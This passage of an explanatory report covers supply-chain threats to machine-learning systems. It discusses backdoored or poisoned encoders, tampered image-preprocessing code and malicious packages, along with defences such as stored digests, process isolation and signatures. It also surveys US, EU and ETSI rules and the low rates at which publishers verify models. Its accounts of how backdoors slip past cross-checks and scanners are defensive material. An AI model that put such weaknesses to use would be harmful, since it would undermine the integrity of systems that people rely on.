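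Comparing the two encoders fails when they are less independent than they appear. Both may have learned from the same poisoned web images or descend from the same undocumented base model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, which would be worth running first. If both encoders receive images from the same compromised resizing routine, they may well agree on the wrong label. Some triggers also mislead uncompromised models, as the diffuse patterns did in the face-recognition tests.

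The firm could also store each photograph before any borrowed code processes it. A person could then check the label, and an engineer could run the photograph through a trusted copy of the software to see whether it produces the same embedding. A mismatch larger than normal rounding error would point to tampering in the resizing code, the compiler or the runtime. This comparison would not expose a backdoor in the encoder's weights if the trusted copy has the same weights.

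A million uncompressed crops of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels take up 3.8 terabytes, at 3.8 MB each. Storing the compressed files as they arrived would take much less space. Privacy is a harder problem than storage. As a compromise, the delivery company could keep the photographs in its vans and send the firm only their digests. If a decision later looked wrong, the company could release that one photograph, and the firm could use the digest to check that nobody had changed it since. This fails if the compromised code can reach the log, because a malicious package running inside the same program could alter the photograph before the program saves it.

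The firm can isolate preprocessing code by running the resizing library as a separate program with no network access, no keys and no way to write to the log or to the classifier's memory. This program and the one running the classifier exchange only pictures, and copying the 150,528 numbers in a resized picture between them takes very little time. The main drawback is the engineering work of setting up and maintaining the boundary.

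Isolation would have contained the false PyTorch package, which needed access to files and the internet. It is also sensible when opening an unfamiliar model, because Digregorio and colleagues showed that Hugging Face's scanners can miss attacks that use newly discovered flaws. After they reported a weakness in "safe mode", Google's security team replied that it did not regard the option as a security boundary. But isolation does not stop a component from passing a false result to the next stage.

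### What the rules require

In the United States, most of the relevant guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy includes model poisoning through the supply chain, where a supplier delivers a compromised model or part of one. It defines common terms for engineers and regulators and surveys the known defences, but sets no requirements. In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published AI data security advice that recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from.

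European rules are more specific. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The Article doesn't prescribe a method, so it doesn't specifically require signatures. A bank's credit-scoring system counts as high-risk. The traffic-sign reader is a less clear case, because the EU regulates AI in type-approved cars mainly through its vehicle rules.

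Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check the current amended text for the date that applies to them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a software bill of materials for most products with digital parts from 11 December 2027. The list need only cover top-level dependencies, so it could include a resizing library but omit another library that the first one calls. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 and has since turned them into a European standard. The requirements include that developers release hashes of the model components they share, and that operators justify in writing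 any use of a poorly documented component.

### How many people check

Nobody seems to have measured how many operators verify a model's signature before using it, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face let publishers sign their changes but had no stated policy on signing. According to Kliukovkin, publishers had begun to sign models in earnest by July 2026, but enforcing signature checks at download was still manual. Nguyen and colleagues also found a lack of provenance checks in developers' code.

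Publishers also rely more on labels and reputation than on inspecting the model itself. When Ajibode and colleagues asked publishers how they verify the base models they build on, 60% named the hub's labels and descriptions and 48% named the maker's reputation. Only 24% said they audit the model by hand or inspect its weights.
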